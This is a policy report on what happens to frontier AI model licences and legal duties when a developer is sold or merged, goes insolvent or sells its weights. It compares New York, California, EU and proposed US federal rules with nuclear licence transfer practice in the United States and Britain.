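# What happens to a frontier AI model's licence when the company or the weights are sold

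## What is a frontier model licence, and what can change hands?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A frontier model licence would be permission from a public authority to train or hold such a model, or to deploy it for customers or inside the company. Researchers and the heads of some AI companies have argued for such licences since at least 2023, noting that airlines, drug makers, power stations and banks already need permissions from governments.

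Before an authority grants a licence, it examines a particular company, its security and its plans. It attaches duties to the licence, known as licence conditions. But companies change owners, merge, go bankrupt and sell what they own, so a licence granted to one company can soon concern another that the authority never examined. It then matters whether the conditions bind the second company, who has to agree to the change, and what anyone can do if the second company is in a country outside the licensing system.

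### Weights

A current AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly at each step. After training, the weights stay fixed. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed American proposal for approving frontier models, describes them as amounting to a single computer file in the developer's lab, of which the lab may keep several copies.

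Most of the expense of making a model comes before the weights file exists. By 2024 the most capable models cost over a hundred million dollars to train, and anyone who obtains the file avoids that expense. *Certified Safe* describes gaining the weights as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself".

Someone who has a model's weights, and the chips and software to run them, can use the existing model as fully as its developer can. They can run it without telling anyone, train it further, and remove the refusals its developer trained into it. The weights alone don't give them the developer's training data, code, or the people who know how to build the next model. An ordinary customer sends requests over the internet to the developer's machines, so the developer can watch the customer's traffic and cut it off, which it can't do to someone who has the weights.

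### What an authority could license

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially another to develop one. A footnote adds that a government could license "either the activity or the entity", which is probably the most important choice in the paper for anyone thinking about company sales.

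A licence for the entity works like a banking licence. The authority approves the developer, which may then carry on a whole class of business until the authority revokes the approval. A licence for an activity can be much narrower and cover one training run, one finished model, or one way of deploying it.

*Certified Safe* shows how the narrow kind might work. It proposes a Federal AI Administration, modelled mainly on the American aviation regulator, with power over any model whose planned training takes more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same threshold, and no model had crossed it when the proposal came out. Before training, the company applies for a training authorisation, which fixes the model's design, the timetable, the amount of computing, the data centres and the security measures. The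 data centres also need approval, at a level that depends on how strong an attacker they could keep out, and similar requirements apply anywhere else the company plans to store the model. During training, the regulator and the company draw up the requirements for deployment. The company then runs experiments to show that the model meets them, and the regulator, with full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments. A model that passes receives a deployment card, which sets out the conditions of lawful deployment and the safety and security measures that must continue afterwards.

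A sale would affect each of these permissions differently, though the effects described here are inferred from how the permissions are designed. A training authorisation covers only the training run, but the weights still exist after the run ends. A developer's licence stays with the developer, so someone who buys only the weights gets no benefit from it and perhaps no obligations either. A model licence applies to the model being sold, but only to the version that was tested. Under *Certified Safe*, further training means repeating a large share of the tests, so a buyer who adapts the model soon holds a version that no regulator has approved. Deployment approval also depends on the setting. A model for trusted employees inside a lab might face fewer requirements on bias than one open to the public, so a regulator could not safely transfer that approval to a buyer who plans a public chatbot.

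A licence could also cover possession. Anderljung and colleagues wanted oversight of development partly because thieves can take a model, or insiders leak it, before it is deployed. One of their precedents is the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most people who possess, use or transfer them must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security risk assessments and admit inspectors. This is the paper's best analogy for weights because the duties fall on whoever has the dangerous thing, even if they never sell or deploy it.

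Use terms, which developers often also call licences, are the private contract or copyright terms on which a developer lets other people use a model. Anderljung and colleagues mention the Responsible AI License, which restricts what people may do with a model that its developer has put online. If a user breaks such terms, it is up to the developer to complain or sue. No public authority has examined the user, and the developer can waive the terms or rewrite them for the next customer. A buyer may therefore have a valid private right to run a model but lack public permission to hold it.

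### Where licensing stands

No international body licenses AI models. In *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), CSIS says international meetings have moved away from safety and governance towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. Congress has enacted neither the 2023 proposal nor the 2024 one. Anderljung and colleagues did not want licensing immediately, because they thought it could burden developers of 2023 models out of proportion to the risk. They reserved it for cases where other regulation looked inadequate. CSIS sees American states' frontier AI laws converging instead on a duty to implement and publish safety frameworks.

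Since June 2026, the United States has had a practice of government clearance before major releases. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers would choose those partners together with the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to attack and defend computer systems. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

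Within a month, the practice had become firmer than that text. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline, OpenAI held back the general launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported for the Associated Press that only customers approved by the administration would have access. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in its announcement, saying that it had shared the names of the participating partners with the government, and added that such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

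Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Later that month, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The text was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who had seen it.

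Commentators disagree about whether to call this licensing. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case for doing so. It argues that the administration now decides, without a statute, what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public may have it. Transformer had reached much the same view in June in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which also criticised the government for stepping in after release and without any agreed threshold of danger. The law firm HSF Kramer finds no formal licensing requirement, only a voluntary review that companies would be rash to refuse while they face the threat of export controls.

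Conner's description seems more useful for day-to-day releases, but the legal form matters more in a sale. No published document names a company as the holder of a clearance and lists conditions it must meet. A buyer of OpenAI would inherit a relationship with the government, and no doubt some pressure, but no known licence that a regulator could refuse to transfer.

### Four ways for a model to change hands

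An invented case makes the problem easier to follow. Suppose that a group of states has agreed on common rules for licensing frontier models. Company A, in one of these member states, has trained model M, and the regulator has granted it a licence that names both the company and the model. The licence has five conditions:

1. Company A keeps the weights of M under a stated security standard.
2. It does not publish the weights.
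3. It monitors the use of M for misuse.
4. It reports serious incidents to the regulator.
5. It remains able to withdraw M from use.

Company B now wants M. It could buy Company A (a share sale), combine with it (a merger), or buy only the weights (an asset sale). Alternatively, Company A could run out of money, and a trustee would then take charge of its property for the creditors under a court's supervision. The table gives the position after each event if the regulator does nothing.

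| Event | Who holds the licence | Who holds the weights | Who owns Company A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sale | Company A | Company A | Company B |
| Merger in which A survives as a subsidiary | Company A | Company A | Company B |
| Merger in which A dissolves into B | Company B, if the law lets the licence pass; otherwise nobody | Company B | Company A no longer exists |
| Asset sale | Company A | Company B, and also Company A if it keeps a copy | The same shareholders |
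| Insolvency, before any sale | Company A | Company A, under the trustee's direction | The same shareholders, who no longer direct it |

A share sale changes who appoints the company's managers and sets its security budget, which lawyers call a change of control. The company, its licence and its file stay the same, so a regulator who looked only at the register would notice nothing. Control can also change when somebody buys Company A's parent, even though Company A itself signs no contract.

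A merger in which Company A disappears is harder to classify. Company law commonly transfers the dissolved company's property and debts to the survivor automatically, so Company B gets the weights without a separate sale. The public licence may not transfer with them. If the licensing law treats the licence as personal to Company A, Company B will have a frontier model without the right to hold it.

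The asset sale separates the licence from the weights most clearly. Company A still holds the licence but may no longer have the weights, which Company B now has without a licence. Unless a law or contract binds Company B, the five conditions apply to a company that can no longer carry them out.

Insolvency does not itself transfer anything to an outsider. It puts someone in charge whose first duty is to creditors and who will usually look for a buyer, through either a share sale or an asset sale. The highest bidder may not have the best security, and the engineers who monitored M may have left before bidding opens. Some deals fit none of the four patterns, such as when a buyer hires a developer's staff and agrees terms for using its models without buying the company.

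### Weights can be sold and kept

Regulators have long experience with changes of ownership in other industries, and nuclear power is the obvious one to learn from. Model weights differ from a reactor because they can be copied. When a utility sells a reactor, it no longer has it, and an inspector can visit the site to check. A company that sells a model's weights can keep a copy, continue running the model, and sell the weights again to another buyer.

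Copies of the weights can remain with others after a sale without anyone acting in bad faith. Backups may hold copies that nobody thought about during the negotiations. A cloud company may store the weights in its data centres, and a business partner may run M for its own customers. A retained copy is any copy that the seller, a cloud host or a partner still has after the sale. Company A can show the regulator that it has deleted a particular file, but it is much harder to show that no other copy exists.

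Retained copies weaken all five conditions, though not equally. For security, if each holder has an independent chance p of losing the weights to a thief in a given year, the chance that at least one of n holders loses them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With an invented p of 2 per cent, the risk is 2 per cent for one holder and almost 6 per cent for three. Real holders will differ in how well they protect the weights, and a thief will target the weakest. Retained copies weaken the ban on publication even more, because a single release by any holder permanently defeats it.

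Monitoring and reporting also fail, but less visibly. Company A can see how people use M on its own machines but not on Company B's, so it cannot report incidents there. Withdrawal is affected most, because Company A can comply fully with condition 5 by shutting down its service as soon as the regulator asks, while M keeps running at Company B.

A share sale doesn't avoid the problem either, although on paper the weights stay where they were. Once Company B controls Company A, it can have the weights copied onto its own servers. As after an asset sale, two companies then hold the weights but there is only one licence, even though nobody has sold the weights.

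## Do today's AI laws and licensing proposals bind whoever acquires the weights?

Today's AI laws and licensing proposals mostly don't bind whoever acquires the weights. The main American and European texts impose duties on the company that trained a model or first put it on the market, and a buyer of finished weights has usually done neither. New York's legislature wrote a rule for buyers in 2025, then replaced it in March 2026 with a duty to renew a form. Under the leading safety bill in Congress, emergency orders would carry over to a model's buyer, but the ordinary duties would not.

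None of these texts creates a licence like the one Company A holds for model M in the invented case. The nearest equivalent is a disclosure statement, which New York will soon require from large developers before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A developer meets the requirement by filing the statement and paying its share of the supervising office's costs. The statute gives the office no express power to refuse a statement, so the process includes nothing like the regulatory consent needed to transfer a nuclear reactor licence.

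### New York's rule for buyers and its replacement

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The changes align New York with California, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, and they replace the whole article from 1 January 2027.

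The 2025 bill put its duties on a "large developer", meaning a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million on computing to train such models. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in the model, including the right to resell it, and kept "none of those rights for themself", the recipient became the large developer. This wording is from the New York State Senate's print A of the bill, but the legislature passed a later version, print B.

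Under print A, Company B would have taken on duties with the model, because receiving the rights would have made it the large developer, whatever its size and even if it had spent nothing on training. It would have needed a written safety and security protocol before deploying M, and it could not have deployed M if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage). "Deploy" included using the model, so these rules would have applied even if Company B kept M in-house.

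The rule's weakness was that it tracked legal rights and ignored who held copies of the weights. If Company A had sold M to Company B but kept the right to run it for existing customers, Company A would have remained the large developer, and Company B would have had a complete copy of the weights and no duties. Sellers can easily keep a right, so a rule that applies only when they keep none would miss many deals. The same gap would have opened if Company A had divided the rights between two buyers, since neither would have received all of them. The rule would also have treated the handover as complete if Company A had signed away every right but left a copy on a backup server.

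The 2026 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the rule for buyers. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and a large frontier developer as one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Nothing in DWT's account suggests that anyone objected to the rule. It was part of the old definition of a developer, which New York replaced with California's.

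### Does a buyer that never trained a model escape?

This answer is a reading of the 2026 wording, which no court has yet applied. Suppose Company B, a cloud provider or investment fund that has never trained a frontier model, buys the weights of M outright. It did not train M or initiate the training, so on the plain wording it is not a frontier developer. It therefore owes no transparency report when it offers M to customers and no incident report when something goes wrong. Company A, which trained M, remains a frontier developer after the sale because the definition covers past training. But most of its duties arise when it deploys a model, uses one internally or learns of an incident involving "its" models, and it no longer has M.

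DWT similarly says that companies that only use, license or host models developed by others are not frontier developers. That list doesn't include outright buyers, but owning the weights seems unlikely to make a difference, since the test is who did the training.

The state's best counter-argument depends on fine-tuning. Under section 1420(9)(b), the original training run and any later fine-tuning both count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model. Suppose Company A used 3 × 10^26 operations to train M, and Company B fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The adapted model's total is 3.01 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model, and Company B has done some of the training. However, section 1420(8) is based on the computing power "the person has used", and Company B has used only 1 per cent of the threshold.

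The narrower reading seems better. Section 1420(9)(b) still serves a purpose under it, which is to stop a developer from splitting one large training effort into several small ones. The wider reading would also turn every firm that lightly adapts a downloadable frontier model into a frontier developer. DWT does not assume this when it advises clients to check whether their own training exceeds the threshold. A determined regulator could still try the wider reading, because the provision covers changes to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the developer made that model. Neither reading covers a buyer who runs M unchanged.

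Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, might also bind Company B. Read alone, subdivision 5 would cover it, because it penalises "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement. But the statute defines "large frontier developer" and not "large frontier model", and the penalty applies where someone lacks a disclosure "as required by this section", which requires one only from large frontier developers. A court could give "any person" its ordinary meaning and hold that the legislature wanted to reach operators of every kind, but it would have to disregard the words "as required by this section". The penalty is also small, at $1,000 a day or $365,000 for a full year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

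Selling Company A can change its legal duties because affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold for a large frontier developer. If Company A earned $200 million last year and a company with revenue of $50 billion buys its shares, Company A probably becomes a large frontier developer, though the text doesn't settle whether the new parent's revenue from before the purchase counts. It must then publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights. If a conglomerate sells Company A to a small fund, Company A may fall below the threshold and lose that duty, although M hasn't changed. A company that buys only the weights and has never trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. If a court decided that a small buyer was a frontier developer, the fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later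 ones would still not apply, because section 1427 limits them to large frontier developers.

Mergers are less of a problem. If Company A merges into Company B, Company B could avoid the Act's obligations only by arguing that it inherited everything from Company A except its status as the company that trained M. A court would probably reject that argument, although the Act has no clause on successors.

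The Act is also more likely to bind a buyer that is a rival lab. A company that has trained its own frontier model is already a frontier developer, and if it is a large one, its framework must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", which most naturally includes a model it has bought. The gap therefore concerns buyers from outside the field, such as cloud hosts, investment funds, defence contractors, and lenders who take the weights when a borrower defaults. The Act probably doesn't cover government buyers, since its definition of "person" lists private bodies and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization".

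Company A could use the gap without selling to an outsider, by moving M to a sister company that has never trained anything. Print A of the 2025 bill directed courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliates had purposely and unreasonably arranged themselves to avoid liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. The 2026 text has no equivalent. The state could still argue that the two companies together are the person who trained M, because the definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". That argument is much weaker against an independent buyer.

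### What New York would learn about a sale

Section 1428(2) requires a developer to renew its disclosure statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the frontier model is transferred or the reported information changes materially. The statement is the large frontier developer's, so after an asset sale the seller presumably has to renew it. But the statement only has to list the developer's own names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so Company A could renew it on time without telling the state anything about Company B or where the weights now are.

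Share sales are disclosed more reliably. The company still owns M after the sale, but a privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more. A new owner on that list is a material change and triggers renewal. For a publicly traded developer, the listing threshold is 50 per cent, so a shareholder with 40 per cent and effective control could be left off.

The state may get more information through the definition of "deploy" than from the disclosure statement. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying", which fits a sale of weights fairly well. If Company A has never released M, selling it to Company B would then count as deploying a new frontier model. Company A would have to publish a transparency report by the time of the sale and, if it is a large developer, summarise its assessments of catastrophic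 risk. There is an exception for giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a buyer planning further training might try to use it. If M is already on the market in the same form, no new report is due.

The supervising office, part of New York's Department of Financial Services, can fix some of this. It decides what the disclosure form must contain, and section 1429 lets it make rules and consider further reporting requirements. It could therefore require sellers to identify the buyer and list any copies they keep. It probably could not classify the buyer as a frontier developer, because the legislature has already defined that term. A buyer that has never trained a frontier model and runs M unchanged seems to escape almost all of the Act.

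### California

New York took its two categories of developer from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, according to DWT. California's duties therefore also depend on having trained a frontier model, so an outsider who buys only the weights probably has no duties there either. A share sale leaves the duties with the developer, as in New York.

California's law differs from New York's in two ways that matter after a sale. DWT notes that California has not given the responsible agency broad rulemaking power, so its officials have less room than New York's to close the gap through regulation. DWT also describes the disclosure statement, which must be renewed when ownership changes, only as a New York requirement. California requires incident reports within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York, but that makes no difference if the company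 running the model is not a developer.

### The European Union

Duties under the EU's AI Act depend on more than who trained the model. They fall on the "provider", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines describes as the entity that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

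A share sale is simple, because Company A is still the provider of M under its new owner. An asset sale is harder, and the FAQ does not mention sales or mergers. Suppose Company B buys M and offers it to European customers under a new brand. Company B meets one part of the definition of a provider, because it markets the model under its own name. But it must also have developed M or had it developed, and buying a finished model does not clearly count as either.

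Who counts as the provider may also depend on whether M was already available in the Union, because the Commission interprets "placing on the market" as the *first* availability there, whether by download, cloud service or any other route. If Company A has already launched M in Europe, Company B's launch is not the first, and Company A remains the provider of a model it no longer controls. Under the Commission's FAQ, providers must keep their documentation up to date throughout the model's life, which Company A could hardly do for a version running on someone else's servers. If M has never been available in Europe, Company B's launch is the first, and the case for treating Company B as the provider is much stronger.

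A buyer can also become a provider by modifying the model, but in the Commission's view only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If M took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, Company B would need more than 10^26, which is itself a frontier-scale training run. The Commission would then expect Company B to document only the changes and the new training data. This rule is reasonable for the many small firms that adapt models the original provider still supervises, but it works badly after a sale, when the original provider may have no further connection with the model.

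The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission expects to assess cases individually, and it might well argue that a company that buys a model outright and sells it under its own name takes the original provider's place. That reading would fit the Act's purpose, but it goes further than the Commission's published definitions.

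### The bills in Congress

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, it was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

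The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model or initiated the training. It also counts fine-tuning together with the original run, but it omits New York's reference to computing power that "the person has used", which makes it easier to argue that a buyer who fine-tunes M has trained a frontier model. Even then, the buyer might have few duties. Only developers in the next tier, those that have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development within 36 months, must publish a safety framework, commission an annual audit and file a disclosure statement. "AI-related development expenditures" means money spent on work such as training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. The price of a finished model doesn't obviously count, so a fund could pay billions for M and still remain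 in the bottom tier.

Like New York's law, the bill requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes. The deadline is tighter, because the developer must renew by the date of the transfer, and the penalty is ten times higher, at $10,000 a day. Federal officials would learn of some sales by the day they close, but this provision would give them no power to block a sale. The bill also penalises only a "large frontier developer" for lacking a statement, which rules out the argument based on the words "any person" that is at least possible in New York.

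The July bill is also less clear than it could be about what a transfer of ownership means. An earlier version from June, the US House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), defined an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights" that make up a particular mathematical function, so owning the model would have meant owning the weights. The July bill instead uses the definition in a 2020 statute on artificial intelligence. If Company A gives Company B a full copy of the weights on terms that allow permanent use, but keeps title to the model, Company A could plausibly say that ownership has not passed.

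The bill's emergency powers go much further. If a developer's work with a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The order binds the developer, its affiliates, the "successors and assigns" of both, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers versions of the model that have been fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and later models trained in substantial part on its weights or outputs. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can lead to ten years in prison. If the Secretary had suspended M before the sale, Company B could not lawfully restart it by buying the weights and adjusting them.

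This is the closest any of these texts comes to making a duty follow the weights, but the orders are temporary. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding of imminent risk. A more serious limit is that the power applies to a *frontier developer's* use of a model. If the danger comes to light after Company A sells M to Company B, the risk arises from Company B's use, and Company B may not be a frontier developer. The Secretary could issue an order against Company A and enforce it against Company B as an assign, but Company A may no longer be doing anything dangerous for the order to restrict.

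The federal bill also appears to contain a drafting error. Its definition of "affiliate" mentions only control through an intermediary, while New York's covers both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the federal definition excludes a parent that directly owns Company A, so the parent's revenue would not count towards the thresholds and an order against Company A would not automatically bind the parent. This would be easy to correct.

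The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. For this purpose alone, it defines a developer as an entity that builds, trains "or owns" a model. Company B could therefore be protected from state law as a developer without having a developer's federal duties. The bill would probably prevent a state from making buyers publish a safety framework. Extending the federal duties to buyers would be easy, because the bill already contains a definition that covers owners.

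Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Neither account mentions a rule on transfers. Anthropic has said it will revise the part that overrides state laws.

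There is no international licence yet whose conditions a buyer could inherit. A treaty that copied the usual American definition of a developer would leave the same gap in its coverage of buyers.

### Share sales and asset sales compared

The table assumes that Company A trained M and that Company B has never trained a frontier model. The entries for asset sales are interpretations of texts that do not address the question directly, except for those on the 2025 rule for buyers and the reach of emergency orders.

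| Text | Whom it binds if B buys Company A | Whom it binds if B buys only the weights |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 2025 (print A) | Company A | Company B if it receives full rights and A keeps none; otherwise Company A |
| RAISE Act, 2026 | Company A, perhaps in a higher tier because of B's revenue | Company A, which must renew its disclosure if it is large; probably not B |
| California's SB 53 | Company A | Company A; probably not B |
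| EU AI Act | Company A | Company A if it had already launched M in the EU; B's position is uncertain, and the case for binding it is stronger if M is new to the EU |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | Company A | Company A; B perhaps, if it fine-tunes M |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order made before the sale | Company A, and B if it counts as an affiliate or knowingly takes part | Company A, and B as an assign |

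## How do nuclear regulators decide whether a licence may pass to a new holder?

Nuclear regulators decide before the deal takes effect, and they look mostly at the buyer, because the plant usually stays the same. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find that the new holder is qualified and the transfer is lawful, then agree in writing. In Britain, nobody can transfer a nuclear site licence, so a new operator must obtain its own. Today's AI laws have no equivalent of either system.

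### The American rule, phrase by phrase

Congress set the basic rule in section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Inalienability of licenses*. The NRC's version for reactors is 10 CFR 50.80, *Transfer of licenses*. Nearly every phrase in its first paragraph blocks a way to bypass the regulator.

The sentence covers a licence "or any right thereunder", so a licensee can't keep the licence in its own name and transfer one of those rights, such as the right to operate the plant, without the regulator's consent. New York's 2025 rule for buyers of AI models was weaker, because a buyer had no duties if the seller kept any right in the model.

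A licensee may not let its licence be "transferred, assigned, or in any manner disposed of" without the regulator's consent. The last phrase is broad, so a merger or lease needs consent whether or not it counts as an assignment.

The words "voluntarily or involuntarily" extend the rule to changes the licensee did not choose, such as a court awarding its plant to a creditor. The NRC may ask an applicant for the existing licensee's written consent or for a court order showing a right to possess the plant. The court order gives the applicant only a right to the property, "subject to the licensing requirements", so a creditor that wins a reactor in court may still lack permission to run it.

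The phrase "directly or indirectly, through transfer of control" covers share sales. A direct transfer changes the licence holder, while an indirect transfer changes only who controls the company that holds the licence. Company B would therefore need consent to buy either Company A or its parent.

The phrase "to any person" makes no exception for companies in the same group. In 2023, the Texas power company Vistra needed consent even to place three of its own new subsidiaries between itself and the company that owned its Comanche Peak plant.

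No licence may be transferred "unless the Commission gives its consent in writing", so a buyer can't rely on the regulator's silence, a missed deadline or an official's encouraging remarks. Section 184 also requires the NRC to obtain "full information" before it consents.

10 CFR 50.80 controls the transfer of licences, so by itself it would not stop a company from selling the reactor. It works because federal law separately forbids anyone to possess or operate a reactor without a licence. The NRC's *Inalienability of licenses* makes this connection explicit for nuclear material by requiring consent before anyone transfers a licensed "right to possess or utilize" plutonium or enriched uranium. Those materials are more like weights than a power station is, because they are portable and dangerous no matter who holds them. An AI regime that copied 10 CFR 50.80 but licensed only training and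 deployment would leave Company B free to buy the weights of M and keep them.

### From application to amended licence

An application to transfer a licence must give the NRC as much information about the buyer's identity and its technical and financial qualifications as an application for a first licence would. It must also explain the purpose of the transfer and describe the deal that led to it. A buyer that sells its electricity on the open market must estimate its operating costs for the five years after the transfer and show where the money to cover them will come from.

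The NRC then puts the application on its website and publishes a notice in the Federal Register. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for Hearings on License Transfer Applications*, people have 30 days to comment in writing. Anyone whose interests the transfer may affect can ask for a hearing. These hearings are less like trials than the NRC's older hearings. The presiding officer, normally the Commission itself, asks the questions, and participants can't subpoena witnesses or documents.

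NRC staff are supposed to approve or refuse a transfer promptly, even while a hearing on it is pending. An opponent who wants to suspend an approval has five days to apply, in no more than ten pages, and must address whether the transfer would cause irreparable harm and whether the challenge is likely to succeed. This may be tolerable for a reactor, which will still be on its site if the Commission later reverses the approval. It would work badly for weights, because Company B could copy M the day after the staff approved the sale, and no later ruling would retrieve every copy. An AI regulator would do better to finish any hearing before the handover.

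The test itself has two parts. The Commission must determine:

1. that the proposed holder "is qualified to be the holder of the license"; and
2. that the transfer is otherwise consistent with the law and with the NRC's own regulations and orders.

The second finding covers, among other things, the statutory bar on foreign control of reactors. If the Commission makes both findings, it "will approve" the application. That wording leaves the Commission little room to refuse a qualified buyer because it would have preferred another or thinks the existing owner was doing a better job.

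The NRC approves a transfer in an order, which can impose conditions on the deal. When the deal closes, the NRC amends the licence to change the names and add any new permanent conditions. Opponents can challenge the amendment only by arguing that it doesn't accurately reflect the approved transfer, so they can't use it to reopen the decision.

### Why the NRC does not review the plant again

NRC staff spend most of a typical transfer review on whether the new holder can pay to run the plant and eventually dismantle it. The largest omission is the reactor's design, because transfers generally change a plant's corporate ownership and not how it operates technically (NRC, 1998, *Streamlined Hearing Process for NRC Approval of License Transfers*). The 1998 rule also let the NRC process transfers without an environmental assessment, and the NRC has no authority to carry out an antitrust review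 when an operating plant changes hands.

The reasoning is sound for reactors, because selling a utility does not change the pressure vessel or the cooling pumps, and the technical limits in the licence still apply. A new owner that wants to alter the plant must follow the same procedures as the old one.

This reasoning is only partly sound for AI models. If Company B runs the same weights with the same safeguards, M should behave as it did before the sale, and the regulator need not repeat every test of its dangerous capabilities. But a reactor stays on the same site, usually with most of the same staff, whereas in an asset sale the weights move to another company's data centre, with different guards and software, and engineers who may never have worked on M. Company A's licence conditions on security and monitoring depend on those things, so a regulator would have to examine the new arrangements.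 It could reasonably do less in a share sale, provided the weights and the staff stayed where they were.

### Energy Harbor's reactors pass to Vistra

In March 2023, Vistra announced an agreement to merge with Energy Harbor, which ran four reactors at three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves transfer of licences*. The Energy Harbor subsidiary that owned the reactors remained the licensed owner but came under Vistra's control, which was an indirect transfer. The licence to operate the reactors passed directly from another Energy Harbor company to Vistra's operating company.

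The companies applied on 14 April 2023, and the NRC published its notice on 22 May. Nobody requested a hearing or sent a comment. The NRC issued its *Order Approving Direct and Indirect Transfer of Licenses* on 28 September, 167 days after the application.

The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, issued the same day, records what its staff checked in that time. They studied five-year financial forecasts for each plant and what would happen if electricity prices or the plants' capacity fell by 10 per cent. Energy Harbor's parent had promised up to $400 million of backup funding for the reactors, and Vistra agreed to take over that promise. The public can't check the forecasts because the NRC withheld the figures as commercially confidential.

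In judging Vistra's technical qualifications, the NRC staff relied heavily on continuity. Vistra expected to keep most of the plants' existing workers under a services contract, and all of them would ultimately report to Vistra's chief nuclear officer. The NRC concluded that day-to-day operation would not change and that Vistra was qualified.

The approval came with three conditions of different kinds:

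- Vistra had to prove that the licensees would have the required insurance on the day of the transfer.
- The companies had to supply the names, addresses and citizenship of the directors and principal officers of four new companies in the ownership chain, at least five business days before closing.
- A permanent condition in the licences requires Vistra's operating company to send the NRC a copy of any application to move major power facilities to its parent or an affiliate. "Major" means worth more than 10 per cent of its net utility plant.

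The permanent condition is meant to stop a parent from gradually stripping a licensee of the assets it needs to run its reactors safely. An AI regulator might want a similar condition to protect a developer's security staff and computing budget. The condition on directors is less reassuring. The application did not say who would sit on some of the boards, so the NRC approved a chain of control before it knew all the directors' names, although it received them before the deal closed.

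On 23 February 2024, the companies told the NRC that they had every regulatory approval they needed. The deal closed on 1 March, and the NRC issued the amended licences that day, as its letter *Issuance of Amendments Related to Order Approving Transfer of Licenses* (2024) records. The NRC had approved the transfer five months earlier, so its review doesn't seem to have been what delayed the deal.

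The NRC (2019) had already approved the transfer of these licences to Energy Harbor in December 2019 as part of a bankruptcy, so it vetted two new holders for the same reactors in less than four years.

### Britain's non-transferable licences

Under section 3(1) of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, a nuclear site licence can be granted only to a company or other corporate body and "is not transferable". When a site gets a new operator, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants a new licence and revokes the old one at the same time.

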